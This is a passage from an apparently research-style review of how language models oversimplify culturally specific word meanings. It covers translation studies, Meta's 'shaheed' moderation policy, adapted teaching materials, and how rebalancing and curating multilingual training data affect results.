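The results also don't follow the likely mix of training data in any simple way. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-14B both come from Chinese developers, but without extra information DeepSeek-R1 did much better in Chinese and Qwen3-14B did better in Spanish. Guo and colleagues don't give separate scores for concepts without counterparts, so it is unclear whether *yuan* is harder for models than a concept that both cultures share.

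### Is the average itself a simplification?

All the tests that compare models with people reduce a country to its most common answers, which may itself oversimplify. Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026), in *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, looked at how much people's answers vary. They gave three models 490 English cues from the Small World of Words, 100 times each, and compared the results with answers from about 100 people per cue. For *beach*, 47% of people answered "sand" first and the others gave 29 different words, while Qwen 2.5 32B answered "sand" every time.

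On average, people gave 38.4 different first answers to a cue, compared with 14.5 for Mistral 7B, 6.8 for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.4 for Qwen. Qwen's answers were also more typical than people's, like those of a single, extremely conventional English speaker. Raising the temperature, which adds randomness to a model's output, made the answers more varied but less typical. No model at any setting matched people's mix of a few common answers and many rare ones.

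The score that Dai and colleagues used can't detect this problem because it depends on which words are in the model's top ten, not on how much probability each one has. A model could score 100% for Britain while giving nearly all its probability to one word. Belay and colleagues acknowledge a similar loss in their test, where three out of five people could decide how a whole country feels about an event.

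National groups also hide differences. Oceania combines two countries, and the Emirates are the only Arab country in the emotion test. *Teaching language models about Arab culture through cross-cultural transfer*, an article from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, notes that the 22 countries with Arabic as an official language differ in food, family life and daily habits, but that models often blur these differences and tend to represent large countries such as Egypt better than small ones such as the Emirates. A model could therefore improve its score for "Arab culture" by matching Egyptian culture more closely.

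A model can also match a country's average without capturing how its people differ. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, had small Llama and Qwen models answer 42 survey questions as if they were real respondents in 30 European countries. When Qwen was given only a respondent's age, sex and birth year, the typical correlation between its country averages and the real ones was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised the correlation to 0.52, but adding more personal details did not consistently improve it. The models had almost no ability to predict individual answers, whichever details they were given. Averaging the real answers from neighbouring countries estimated a country's average better than any of the models did.

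These were opinions, but the same thing could happen with word associations. Wang also points out that a country's name may lead a model to repeat what people say about that country instead of what its people think. Both kinds of answer can produce the same average, so a model that scores well on British associations may have learned how Britons think or only how others imagine them.

Averaged associations can still show which group a model resembles. If a model's associations fit American answers better than British ones, and both lists come from the same number of people, the model leans towards American associations, even if no American has exactly the listed ones. But using such a list as a target, as CultureSteer does, is a problem because a model can then improve its score by becoming more stereotypical.

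Researchers could reduce this risk by comparing the probability a model gives to each answer with the share of people who gave it. A model that always answers "sand" would then score lower, because 53% of people said something else. Researchers could also score individual Britons against the British and American lists, leaving each person's own answers out of the lists. If most Britons fit the British list only slightly better than the American one, a model that leans slightly American would be well within the range of ordinary British speakers.

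## What harm do oversimplified readings do?

Most of the tests so far showed only that a model gave a wrong answer. A wrong answer does harm when it affects someone, such as a reader or pupil who relies on it or a person whose post is removed. The evidence for such harm varies widely by field. In content moderation, documented events have affected real users. In translation and teaching, researchers have measured effects on texts or on people's ratings of them. In dictionaries and health care, harm is only a plausible risk.

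### A bun that disappears in translation

A character in the classic Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber* complains that someone has become a *xiāng bōbo* again and nobody can get hold of them. The phrase literally means a steaming hot bun, and figuratively a person everyone wants. Ito Sohei's published Japanese translation keeps the bun and adds the meaning in brackets. In *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation*, Wang and Di (2026) gave this line to eight models, mostly from 2025, and all eight dropped the bun. Some used a standard Japanese idiom for a person in demand, and others wrote that the person was popular.

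The models evidently interpreted the phrase correctly, but their wording lost an association. A Japanese reader gets the point of the remark but not the image from Chinese cooking. Wang and Di found that models usually adapted expressions to Japanese norms in this way instead of keeping the Chinese image.

The full test used 500 short passages from the novel. Sixteen Chinese and Japanese students and professors shared the work of rating the translations from 1 to 5, without labels showing which came from a model.

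| What the passage depends on | Average of eight models | Published translation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants, animals and landscape | 3.82 | 4.33 | 0.51 |
| Clothing, food and other objects | 3.87 | 4.39 | 0.52 |
| Religion and myth | 3.64 | 4.23 | 0.59 |
| Idioms, proverbs and riddles | 3.47 | 4.17 | 0.70 |
| Customs, kinship and etiquette | 3.40 | 4.23 | 0.83 |
| All passages | 3.64 | 4.27 | 0.63 |

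The models came closest to Ito on things a translator can name and fell furthest behind on social relationships. They also lagged more in conveying cultural meaning (by 0.66 points) than in fluency (0.44). Readers who know no Chinese have little reason to suspect that a fluent sentence is missing anything.

The comparison probably favours Ito, who revised his translation four times over nearly fifty years and had the whole novel to work from, while the models apparently translated short passages in isolation. The student raters had also helped to select the passages from an edition containing Ito's translation, so some may have recognised it, and his explanatory brackets make it easy to identify anyway.

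Readers also disagree about whether losing the bun matters. The professors gave Ito 4.52 for readability, while the students gave him 3.70, lower than they gave some of the models. In interviews, the professors tended to want a style that suits an old novel, and the students wanted something easy to read. The loss of cultural content is measured, but not every reader would call it a harm.

Developers could easily miss this loss of meaning, because few can afford sixteen expert raters and many rely on automatic scores. Wang and Di tried four scoring methods, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro as judges. The scores for individual passages had almost no relation to the human ratings. *From Words to Worlds* (2026), which tests translation systems on more than 7,900 culturally loaded expressions, also reports recurring failures that existing benchmarks and metrics don't reveal.

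### An email in the wrong tone

A misleading translation could cause someone to miss a deadline at work. In *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025) give the example of a Japanese employee who is asked whether a report will be ready by 5 p.m. and answers that it is possible. The answer may signal doubt, but an American who reads a literal translation may take it as a yes.

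That example is hypothetical. In their experiment, Tenzer and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.5 translate five fictional emails from an American employee to a Japanese supervisor, including one asking for a two-day extension. They used three prompts. One only asked for a translation, one added that the reader was a Japanese supervisor, and one also explained Japanese business etiquette. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4.5 kept the supervisor's first name and added a polite suffix, although Japanese business etiquette calls for the family name and a job title.

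Fifty native speakers of Japanese then rated the emails on seven-point scales.

| Prompt | Appropriate tone | Willingness to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Translation only | 5.52 | 5.41 |
| Names the reader's culture | 5.72 | 5.55 |
| Also explains etiquette | 5.83 | 5.64 |

The measured effect is small. Even the simplest prompt produced emails rated well above the midpoint. Each participant also saw all three versions of every email, which probably made the differences easier to notice than they would be for a supervisor who receives only one. Nobody refused a real request. Without a human translation for comparison, we also can't tell how far the 5.83 rating is from what a good translator would achieve.

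The experiment measured tone, not word meaning, so it is only indirect evidence about oversimplified readings. Telling GPT-4.5 who the reader was produced about two thirds of the improvement in tone, so the model had already learned much of the etiquette but didn't use it by default. A shortage of Japanese text can't be the main cause of the tone problems that this corrected.

### How Meta treated the word *shaheed*

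The best-documented harm came from a written policy, not from a language model's mistake. Meta, which runs Facebook and Instagram, keeps a list of people and organisations it considers dangerous. It removed posts that called anyone on the list *shaheed*, because its rules counted the word as praise. Meta reasoned that the Arabic word means "martyr", and that "martyr" is a compliment in English.

Meta acknowledged that *shaheed* has several meanings and no direct English equivalent. Arabic speakers also use it for people who die in accidents, wars or natural disasters, and some families use it as a first name or surname. New Zealand's government used its plural for the victims of the Christchurch shooting. Many other languages have borrowed the word, so the policy affected them as well as Arabic.

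In 2023 Meta asked the Oversight Board, a body it had created to review its moderation, whether to change the rule. In its March 2024 opinion, *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”*, the Board found that the rule restricted free expression far too much. As an example, it described a resident who complains about the state of a local road. If the road is named after someone on the list, with *shaheed* as an honorific, Meta would remove the complaint. The usual exceptions for news reporting and neutral discussion didn't apply. A removal also brought a severe strike against the user, and users with enough strikes could lose their accounts.

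Meta told the Oversight Board that *shaheed* probably led to more removals than any other single word or phrase on its platforms. It also accepted that it had been removing posts, particularly those by Arabic speakers, that weren't meant as praise.

This mistake has the same form as English-sense transfer, except that people made it when they wrote the policy. Software helped enforce the policy, since an automated classifier first reviewed Arabic posts. But the rule would have required removing the complaint about the road even if the classifier could distinguish every sense of *shaheed*, so more Arabic training text wouldn't have prevented the removal.

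The rule may also have affected Meta's classifiers. Human reviewers' decisions help to train them, according to Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed”* (2024), the company's response to the opinion. Each time a reviewer followed the rule and marked a harmless use as a violation, a classifier could learn to connect the word itself with violations. The Board also worried that a moderator or a classifier could easily remove mourners' posts by mistake. A post that calls the victim of an attack *shaheed* and condemns the attackers by name breaks no rule, but it contains both the word and a name from the list.

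How often such mistakes happened is unknown, because Meta measured accuracy for its whole policy on dangerous people and organisations, not for this word. The Board commissioned an analysis of more than 12,000 public posts containing the word after the Hamas attacks of October 2023, and only two supported Hamas. That count may be too low, because the researchers could see only posts that were still online, and supportive posts were presumably more common among those Meta had already removed.

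A minority of the Board disagreed with the opinion. Some wanted to keep the ban because terrorist groups use *shaheed* to glorify killers, which can help them recruit. Others preferred caution because there was little data on the harm the word causes or the number of wrongful removals. In July 2024 Meta committed to following the majority's recommendation. It would remove a post that calls a listed person *shaheed* only if the post broke another rule or contained a sign of violence, such as a picture of a weapon or a reference to a listed attack.

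### Eggs at Eid

Teachers use language models to adapt exercises for their pupils, and the results can look right but get the culture wrong. Suchdev and Lovato (2026), in *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?*, had three models from 2025 (Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) adapt 60 English mathematics problems for schools in India, Pakistan and Italy, working in seven languages. In Urdu and Sindhi, an Easter egg hunt became an egg-search competition on Eid. Egg hunts aren't an Eid tradition, so the adaptation uses "Eid" as little more than a local name for Easter.

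Another of the audit's findings, that the models confused India with Bangladesh, is much less certain than it looks. Suchdev and Lovato infer this because the models gave prices in *taka*, Bangladesh's currency, in 77 of 101 cases when the prompt asked for Bengali problems for pupils in India. But *taka* is also the ordinary Bengali word for the Indian rupee, and India's banknotes use it in their Bengali text. Neither annotator knew Bengali, although they consulted colleagues about ambiguous cases.

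Many of the 77 answers may therefore be correct. If so, the audit itself gave a Bengali word only its best-known international sense. The other example of this confusion, in which one model replaced a Western song with "Amar Sonar Bangla", is also ambiguous, because the song is Bangladesh's national anthem but is by Rabindranath Tagore, who came from Calcutta. A Bengali teacher from India could settle the question by checking whether the problems contain other signs of Bangladesh, such as its cities or currency symbol.

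Suchdev and Lovato also used entropy to measure how varied the names, foods, places and other details were. Entropy is high when many options appear about equally often and low when a few are repeated. It was lower in the adapted problems than in the English originals for all 21 combinations of model and language, and the drop was statistically clear in 19 of them.

The average drop was only about 0.2 bits, but for people's names it was 2.64 bits. Each bit doubles the number of equally likely options, so this is like cutting the pool of names to about a sixth (2^2.64 ≈ 6.2). The word-association results were similar, with a model answering "sand" every time to *beach*. Each name suits the country, but a class that works through all 60 problems sees the same few names repeatedly.

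The method probably exaggerates the loss somewhat. The models adapted each problem separately, without access to the names they had already used, while a teacher adapting a whole worksheet could avoid repeats. To compare languages, Suchdev and Lovato also translated the details back into English with Google Translate, which may have merged different local foods into one English word.

The audit measured effects on teaching materials, not on pupils. Subtracting eggs is the same arithmetic whether a problem is set at Eid or Easter, but Suchdev and Lovato cite research in which unfamiliar settings made word problems more mentally demanding, so some effect on learning is plausible. Many pupils could be affected, because 37% of teachers in a 2024 OECD survey, which the paper also cites, said they used generative AI for work.

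### Dictionaries and medical interpreting

A dictionary could pass an oversimplified reading on to people who look the word up because they don't know it. San Martín and Trekker (2026), in *Introducing Human-Centeredness in AI-Assisted Lexicography*, describe a workflow in which a model drafts a definition and a lexicographer corrects it. They warn that an early draft can narrow the lexicographer's thinking, and that tired or hurried editors may check it less carefully.

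The danger seems greatest when a draft leaves out a sense. If a draft entry for Lingala *mwana* gave only "child", an editor would find nothing false in it and would have to think of the younger relatives and dependants without prompting. San Martín and Trekker suggest that lexicographers finish their own analysis before seeing the model's draft, and that the model draw on texts the lexicographers have chosen. Their paper proposes a framework but reports no measurements, so both the risk and the remedies still need testing.

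Researchers who use models to analyse texts could run into the same problem. *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science* argues, without measuring the effect, that a model might interpret political texts from several countries through the same dominant ideas. A comparison of those countries would then partly reflect the model. A fluent explanation in the local language could make the mistake harder to notice.

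In medicine, a missing sense could be more serious. Shona speakers in Zimbabwe may describe distress as *kufungisisa*, literally "thinking too much", and the complaint can overlap with depression and anxiety. If a translation tool gave a doctor only the literal words, the doctor might take them as a remark about a busy mind and not ask further questions. The translation studies make such an error plausible, but they used an old novel and office emails, so they can't show how often it would happen in a clinic or whether it would harm patients.

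### Could generated text make the problem worse?

An oversimplified reading may also affect future models. People publish text that models have written or influenced, and developers collect it from the web to train the next models. San Martín and Trekker warn that dictionary entries could feed this loop, with each round making the distortion a little stronger.

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha measured one part of this process in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024). They asked 118 Indian and American participants to write about topics chosen to bring out their cultural practices and values. A randomly chosen half received AI suggestions as they typed, and the other half wrote without them. The suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing towards Western styles and saved the Americans more effort than the Indians. Agarwal and colleagues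 didn't train a new model on the essays, so the experiment shows a change in people's writing, not the complete loop.

A return to the invented word *dorva* shows why that change matters. The word means "loaf" in 2% of its uses and "bridge" in the rest. Suppose that models write 30% of the text in each new training collection, and that they use the loaf sense half as often as the collection they learned from. The share of loaf uses in the next collection is then

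next share = 0.7 × share in human writing + 0.3 × 0.5 × current share

If people keep using the word as they always have, the loaf sense's share falls from 2% to 1.7% and then settles at about 1.65%, because human writing keeps it from falling further. The odds against the loaf sense rise from 49 to 1 to about 60 to 1. But if people's own usage drifts along with the text around them, the share shrinks by 15% each round. After five rounds it is below 0.9%, and the odds are about 112 to 1. The loop is therefore much more damaging if models change how people write, and the experiment with Indian writers suggests they can.

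The other assumptions have some support, since models tend to overuse common answers and developers already train on machine-translated text. But the figures "30%" and "half as often" are invented, and developers could weaken the loop by filtering out generated text.

None of these studies followed a real word through a full round of the loop. Researchers could start by having native speakers label how writers used a few local words on web pages from before and after chatbots became common. A decline in the local senses would be consistent with the loop, although migration, schooling and television also change how people use words.

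## Does giving small languages a larger share of training help?

Rebalancing is the easiest remedy for imbalanced training data because it needs no new text. Google used it for its multilingual BERT model in 2018, and many developers have done the same since. The drawback is that training has to repeat the smaller languages' sentences, sometimes many times.

### Temperature sampling

The usual method is temperature sampling. If a language has *n* tokens, the training program draws text from it with probability

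*q* = *n*^α ÷ (sum of *n*^α over all the languages)

Every language keeps its natural share when α is 1, and all languages get equal shares when α is 0. Values in between narrow the gaps. Developers often quote the temperature, τ, which is 1/α.

Suppose a collection has 900 billion English tokens and 1 billion Bangla ones, and the training run lasts one trillion tokens.

| α | τ | Bangla's share | Passes through the Bangla text | A model that used this α |
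|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.11% | 1.1 | – |
| 0.7 | 1.43 | 0.85% | 8.5 | multilingual BERT (2018) |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.2% | 32 | XLM (2019) |
| 0.3 | 3.33 | 11.5% | 115 | XLM-R (2019), mT5 (2020) |
| 0 | – | 50% | 500 | – |

At α = 0.3, Bangla gets about a hundred times its natural share and English still makes up 88.5% of training, but the program has to go through the Bangla text about 115 times. Real collections have the same problem. *UniMax* (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023) reports that English has over 92,000 times as many characters as Yoruba in mC4. With α at 0.3 and a trillion tokens, the text in that collection's smallest languages repeats more than 100 times.

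### The senses keep their proportions

Sampling a language more often doesn't change the ratio between a word's senses or add new contexts. If the Bangla text uses a word as a name 20 times, 115 passes give the model 2,300 uses, all from the same 20 sentences.

Rebalancing should help with some oversimplified readings much more than others. It could reduce English-sense transfer, since French text about neckties would make up more of the training data. It could also help when two languages share a spelling, because it changes how often the word appears in each language's training text. Senses that are too rare to learn could benefit as well. But rebalancing does not change how rare a sense is relative to the word's other senses within one language, and that imbalance seems to cause dominant-sense bias.

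Giving a language a larger share of training also does not change the balance between the countries where it is spoken. If a German collection has seven texts about Germany for every one about Austria, that ratio stays the same when the developer doubles the share of German. A developer who had labelled the texts by country could apply the same formula to countries instead, and α = 0.3 would cut the ratio from 7 to 1 to about 1.8 to 1. Chung and colleagues ask whether language is the right unit and suggest looking at methods that count each speaker equally.

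### How often can developers repeat the same text?

A model overfits when it trains on the same sentences so often that it starts to memorise them and gets worse at predicting new text in that language. Chung and colleagues saw this in Yoruba with α at 0.3. In the shorter of their training runs, overfitting was obvious only in the largest model, with 13 billion parameters. In a longer run it also appeared in a much smaller model, so earlier tests that used small models and short runs could easily have missed it.

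Their alternative, UniMax, limits the number of passes over each language's data. Starting with the smallest language, it allocates each one an equal share of the remaining budget unless that would exceed the limit. In that case, the language gets only the permitted number of passes, and the rest goes to the larger languages. With a limit of four, Bangla in the example would get 4 billion tokens, or 0.4% of training, which is nearly four times its natural share but far below 11.5%.

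UniMax outperformed temperature sampling on questions that native speakers had written in nine languages. In Swahili, it scored higher than temperature sampling with α = 0.3 despite using less Swahili text. English scores were only about one point lower with UniMax than with natural sampling, although English made up about 1% of training instead of 47.7%.

Earlier research found that about four passes through a single collection were nearly as good as new text, but more recent work suggests that a limit of four may be too strict. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 models at Apple. Their main experiments restricted German to between 50 million and 1 billion tokens and mixed it with fresh English. The best number of passes through the limited data reached 15 to 20, apparently because the fresh English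 delayed overfitting.

Each extra pass still adds less than the one before. Sedova and colleagues describe the value of *r* passes through *n* tokens as

effective tokens = *n* × [1 + *r*₁(1 − e^(−(*r* − 1)/*r*₁))]

where *r*₁ is a constant fitted to the results. If *r*₁ were 10, a figure chosen only for illustration, four passes would be worth 3.6 passes of new text, 20 would be worth 9.5, and 115 would be worth 11. Almost all the last 95 passes would be wasted, even before counting any harm from overfitting.

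For the Bangla example, 15 to 20 passes would mean a share of 1.5% to 2%, or an α of about 0.6. This is a rough guide at best, because the largest model in the study had 805 million parameters, and the best number of passes fell as models grew and rose as training got longer.

Adding new text worked better than repeating the same text more, even when the new text was of somewhat lower quality. In a separate experiment on English web pages, the researchers repeated either the best 1% of the pages or the best 10%. By 30 billion tokens, the best 10% gave a clearly lower loss (2.33 against 2.80). New text can also change the proportions of a word's senses, which this experiment didn't test.

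### Does English take up space that other languages need?

Languages may compete for a model's limited capacity, but they also help each other, and a small language can do worse when a model is trained on it alone. Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026), in *Mix, Don't Tune*, gave models only 200 million tokens of Arabic and varied how much English they added. The best share of Arabic for predicting new Arabic text was 33% for a model with 380 million parameters, 14% for one with 600 million and 10% for one with 1.43 billion.

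That fall is less dramatic than it looks because the larger models also trained for longer. A 10% share of the longest run was still enough for about 50 passes through the Arabic text. Even so, adding English helped the larger models about as much as doubling or tripling the Arabic text would have.

On a test of school science questions, the benefit was equivalent to training on up to 13 times as much Arabic text. But the researchers had machine-translated the questions from English, and the facts they test are the same in any language. A model could learn the answers from English pages without improving its understanding of culturally specific words such as *makloube*.

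In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) varied the share of English from zero to 100% in the training data of models covering 30 languages. When they kept the total at 100 billion tokens, the loss in other languages stayed fairly level until English reached about 40%, then began to rise. When they kept 90 billion tokens of other languages and added English on top, even a 60% share of English did no harm. The amount of text in the other languages seems to matter more than their share of the total.

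This is evidence against the simplest version of the imbalance account, in which a high share of English is itself harmful, but it concerns only average loss. *Hubble* found that models memorised particular passages less well when developers added other text, and a rare word sense may behave more like one of those passages than like an average sentence.

Foroutan and colleagues also compared natural sampling with temperature sampling (α of about 0.3) as they increased the number of languages from 25 to 400. With natural sampling, the loss hardly changed. With temperature sampling, it rose by up to about 0.1, partly because the larger languages got less text and partly, the researchers argue, because the text in the smallest ones is so noisy. One audit that Chung and colleagues cite found that only 40% of the documents labelled Marathi in mC4 were well-formed Marathi. Repeating that text 100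 times in training also repeats its mistakes. The rise in loss is an average, so some of the smallest languages may still have gained.

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, did find competition for capacity, in a study of 774 training runs. They fitted the loss in each language to

loss = *L* + *A* × *K*^0.11 ÷ *N*^a + *B* × *K*^−0.04 ÷ *D*^b

where *K* is the number of languages, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens per language. The other letters are constants. The 0.11 means that each added language puts some strain on the model's capacity. The −0.04 means that each language needs slightly less text of its own, because it benefits from the others. To serve four times as many languages equally well, a developer would need a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total, which is 32% less text per language.

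The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because Longpre and colleagues gave every language an equal share of training, so each added language took up as much of it as English did. Under natural sampling, where each language's share is proportional to the amount of text available, the 400th language takes up almost none of the training.

Longpre and colleagues also found that languages with the same script interfere with each other less, on average, than languages with different scripts. This is consistent with the finding that models handle Arabic place names worse when Persian or Urdu uses the same spelling. Sharing can help overall, as it did in the experiments of Kallini and colleagues, and still cause errors with the few words whose meanings differ, which a study of average loss would not show.

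### Better Danish, better Danes?

A model that gets better at a language might also pick up more of its speakers' culture. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested this by looking at opinions. They asked nine models, in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese, to imagine surveying people about a topic such as same-sex marriage. The prompts never named a country. The models came from Google's Gemma 2 family, the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 family and OpenAI's series from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o.

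Another model, GPT-4.1 mini, labelled each imagined answer as for, against or neither. Seven answers for, one against and two neither would give a score of 7/8. The researchers compared these scores with the share of real people in favour, taken from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. They then checked whether models that did better on ordinary tests in a language also matched its speakers' opinions more closely.

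More capable Gemma models matched speakers better in all four languages. For OLMo, the relationship between capability and match was positive in Danish (a coefficient of 0.44) and Dutch (0.29) but unclear in English and Portuguese. For OpenAI's models, it was unclear in Danish and Dutch and negative in English (−0.24) and Portuguese (−0.30), meaning that more capable models matched English and Portuguese speakers less well. Each of these figures is based on very few models, because there were only nine across the three families.

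Rystrøm and colleagues also checked whether each model was closer to American opinions than to those of the countries where people natively speak the language (for English, countries such as Britain and Kenya). Their published answer differs sharply from the one in an earlier version they posted in February 2025.

| Language | Closer to American opinions, February 2025 version | Closer to American opinions, published version |
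|---|---|---|
| English | 6 of 6 models | 9 of 9 models |
| Danish | 3 of 6 | 1 of 9 |
| Dutch | 5 of 6 | 0 of 9 |
| Portuguese | 0 of 6 | 9 of 9 |

Between the versions, the researchers added the OLMo models, replaced the model that labelled the answers and changed parts of the analysis. The results for Dutch and Portuguese reversed. In the published version, the researchers suggest that a language spoken mainly in one country, such as Danish, gives models more uniform text, which protects against an American lean. That would be an exception to the idea that imbalanced training data causes the problem, since Danish makes up very little of most training data. But the earlier results for Dutch suggested the opposite, so it would be unwise to rely on either version.

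The study didn't vary any model's training data, and it measured values, not word meanings. A model could correctly estimate how many Danes support same-sex marriage and still miss what a Danish word brings to mind.

### Models built for more languages, or for one

If training on a wider mix of languages helps, it should reduce mistakes with meanings. Apertus 70B seems to support this, with the lowest average rate of invalid meanings in the language-spilling benchmark. However, it led OpenAI's o3-mini by only about one percentage point, and the gap depended heavily on which languages were tested. Apertus's rate in Russian was 8.6%, while no other model got below 18%, and the two models tie at 21% if Russian is excluded. In Japanese, its rate was 36.6%, the fourth worst of the 16 models, and excluding that language widens its lead to three points.

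Apertus also differs from the models it was compared with in size, data sources and later training, so its result can't be attributed to the language mix alone. Badanin and two colleagues created the benchmark and also helped to build Apertus. This overlap doesn't make the scores wrong, but an independent test would be more convincing.

Comparing models of similar size is slightly fairer. Aya Expanse 8B, which Cohere designed for many languages, averaged 24% on the same benchmark, far better than Llama 3.1 8B's 41%. But Qwen 3 8B, probably trained mostly on English, did even better, at 21%.

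The best evidence that English influence varies with training comes from grammar. A French speaker says *je joue du violoncelle*, literally "I play of the cello", but a model influenced by English might prefer *je joue le violoncelle*. Nakai, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *I play of the cello*, built 5,583 such sentence pairs in seven languages and compared the probabilities that 39 models gave the two sentences in each pair, adjusting for length and word frequency. The eleven models with a stronger focus on languages other than English favoured the native phrasing more in their focus languages than in other non-English languages.

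For Japanese, Nakai and colleagues also included sentences that copied German, Swedish, French, Portuguese or Chinese patterns. Models had more trouble distinguishing native Japanese phrasing from the English patterns than from the others. This kind of comparison with third languages, which the language-spilling benchmark lacked, makes a specifically English influence much more likely. Larger models did little better than smaller ones.

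Most of these sentences test constructions, but a few come close to testing word senses. Swedish, for example, has a separate verb, *bädda*, for making a bed. A model that prefers *jag gjorde sängen* is giving the Swedish word for "made" a use that only the English word has. Nakai and colleagues couldn't obtain the exact training shares of the specialised models, so their results can't show how much extra Swedish or Japanese text it takes to fix such errors.

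Developers can also change a model's strengths after pretraining, so they may not need to repeat pretraining to improve a model's performance in a language. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (Jain and Chopra, 2026) compared Sarvam-m, which an Indian company tuned for use in India, with Magistral. Both were built on the same pretrained French-made model. On 20 everyday requests for advice, Sarvam-m gave its better answers in English and Hindi, and Magistral in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. Another model judged the answers, and the study did not test word senses.

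A model trained on a single language avoids competition from other languages, but it also can't learn from them. Longpre and colleagues compared training a two-billion-parameter model from scratch in one language with continuing from a multilingual model. Starting from scratch became the better choice only after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. A developer with 1 billion tokens of Bangla would have to train on them at least 144 times to reach even the lower figure. A single-language model would also still learn each word's senses in the proportions its text contains, so it could misread *maya* even with no English in its training data.

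### The experiment nobody has reported

None of the studies described so far varied the mix of languages and then tested culturally specific word senses. Studies by Foroutan, Longpre, Sedova, Jeha and their colleagues varied the mix but measured loss or general ability. Studies by Badanin, Nakai, Rystrøm and their colleagues tested something closer to meaning or culture, but on finished models that differ in many ways at once. Mukherjee and colleagues came closest with their bilingual models, but they measured how English words shifted.

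Loss is a poor measure of how well a model distinguishes a word's senses. Suppose that *dorva*, the invented word that can mean a bridge or a loaf, makes up one in every 10,000 tokens. Always identifying the intended sense would lower a model's average loss by at most 0.00001 nats per token. The differences in loss between training mixes in these studies are often thousands of times larger. A new mix could therefore clearly improve the loss even if the model got worse at every word like *dorva*.

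Anyone with access to the models that Foroutan and colleagues have already trained could give them sentences with ambiguous local words and see whether accuracy changes with the share of English in the training data. If English is the problem, errors like the French neckties should become rarer as that share falls.

A second experiment could help show why models misread *makloube*. One model would train on all the available Arabic text and another on a random tenth of it, with the same English text and the same number of passes through the Arabic. The dish would appear about ten times as often in the first model's training data, but the ratio of the "dish" sense to the "flipped" sense would be the same in both. If the first model interpreted the word much better, scarcity would be a large part of the problem, and a bigger share of Arabic might help. If both models did equally badly, adding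 more of the same kind of Arabic text would be unlikely to help, and developers would need text that uses the word differently.

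## Does adding culturally rich data help?

Unlike rebalancing, curation can change how often each sense of a word appears relative to the others, because it adds text that uses the word differently. Developers can curate data in four ways, each of which would have a different effect on a word like *makloube*, which names an Arabic dish and also means "flipped".

- **Selecting native text:** A developer looks for sources where local people write about ordinary life, such as recipe forums. The dish sense then appears more often and in more varied sentences, provided that people have written them.
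- **Labelling text by culture:** Each text gets a tag for the culture or place it concerns. This adds no new uses of *makloube*, but it may help a model connect the dish with the settings where people talk about it.
- **Commissioning examples:** Speakers write sentences or rate a model's answers. They can supply senses that people rarely write down, though a handful of speakers then stand in for a whole community.
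- **Generating synthetic examples:** Another model writes the text. This is the cheapest way to get thousands of sentences, but that model may misread the word too.

The amount of new text needed depends on how common the word is. The invented word *dorva* means "loaf" in 2% of its uses. If it occurs 1,000 times in the training text, 89 new sentences about the loaf would raise that share to 10%. If it occurs a million times, it would take about 89,000. Commissioning enough sentences for pretraining is therefore realistic only for rare words. Fewer might be enough in post-training, which uses much less text.

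A higher share of examples with the culturally specific meaning isn't always better. If people use a word to mean "loaf" only 2% of the time, a model trained on data where that share is 10% could start interpreting the word as "loaf" when the writer meant "bridge". Making the "loaf" sentences more varied may help more than adding more of them.

### What people know but don't write down

Some cultural knowledge is hard to find on the web. For *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) collected 3,490 questions, mostly about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture. Arabic speakers said they knew the answers to all the questions about social norms but only 20% of those about language, proverbs and slang. The researchers also searched for each question on Google and had GPT-4o grade the best of the top ten pages from 1 to 10. The pages averaged only 2.3 for social norms but 7.2 for language. The pattern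 was similar for Chinese, while for Japanese the pages scored low in every category. People may see little reason to write down what everyone around them knows, and commissioning new data is one way to collect this knowledge.

Where plenty of native text exists, training on it can help a great deal. Guo and colleagues also tested the Swallow models, which are existing models trained further on Japanese text. On questions about Japanese language, proverbs and slang, Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.0 out of 10, and its Swallow version scored 4.6. Gemma 2 9B scored 2.3, and its Swallow version scored 5.1. The Swallow models were also given extra training in following Japanese instructions, so the added text may not account for all of the improvement.

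Developers usually judge training text by how well models trained on it do on general tests, which may not favour local senses of words. *ÜberWeb* (2026) reports that better curation of non-English web text slightly raised English scores for 12 of the 13 languages it paired with English. But those scores came from tests of school and academic knowledge. A filter that raises them could still remove the casual chat where people use local senses.

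### Labelling text by culture

Sahu and colleagues, who measured how much cultural content training datasets contain, also tested whether their labels could improve a model. They used Tiny Aya, Cohere's multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, and an instruction dataset of 3.1 million samples, most of them translations of 50,000 English prompts into 66 other languages.

In one experiment, they took the finished version of Tiny Aya and trained it further on only the samples labelled as cultural, about 15% of the total. In the other, they trained the base version on all the samples and put the labels between the prompt and the answer in only half of them, so that the model would also learn to work without labels. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points. The first experiment's baseline is the finished model, and the second's is the base model trained on the same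 samples without labels.

| Test | What it measures | Cultural samples only | All samples, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| NormAd | whether behaviour is acceptable in a given country | +0.2 | +8.0 |
| BLEnD | everyday knowledge about different countries | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| BBQ | answering without relying on stereotypes | 0.0 | +6.0 |
| Global-MMLU-Lite | general knowledge | −1.6 | +2.3 |
| MGSM | mathematics | −5.0 | 0.0 |

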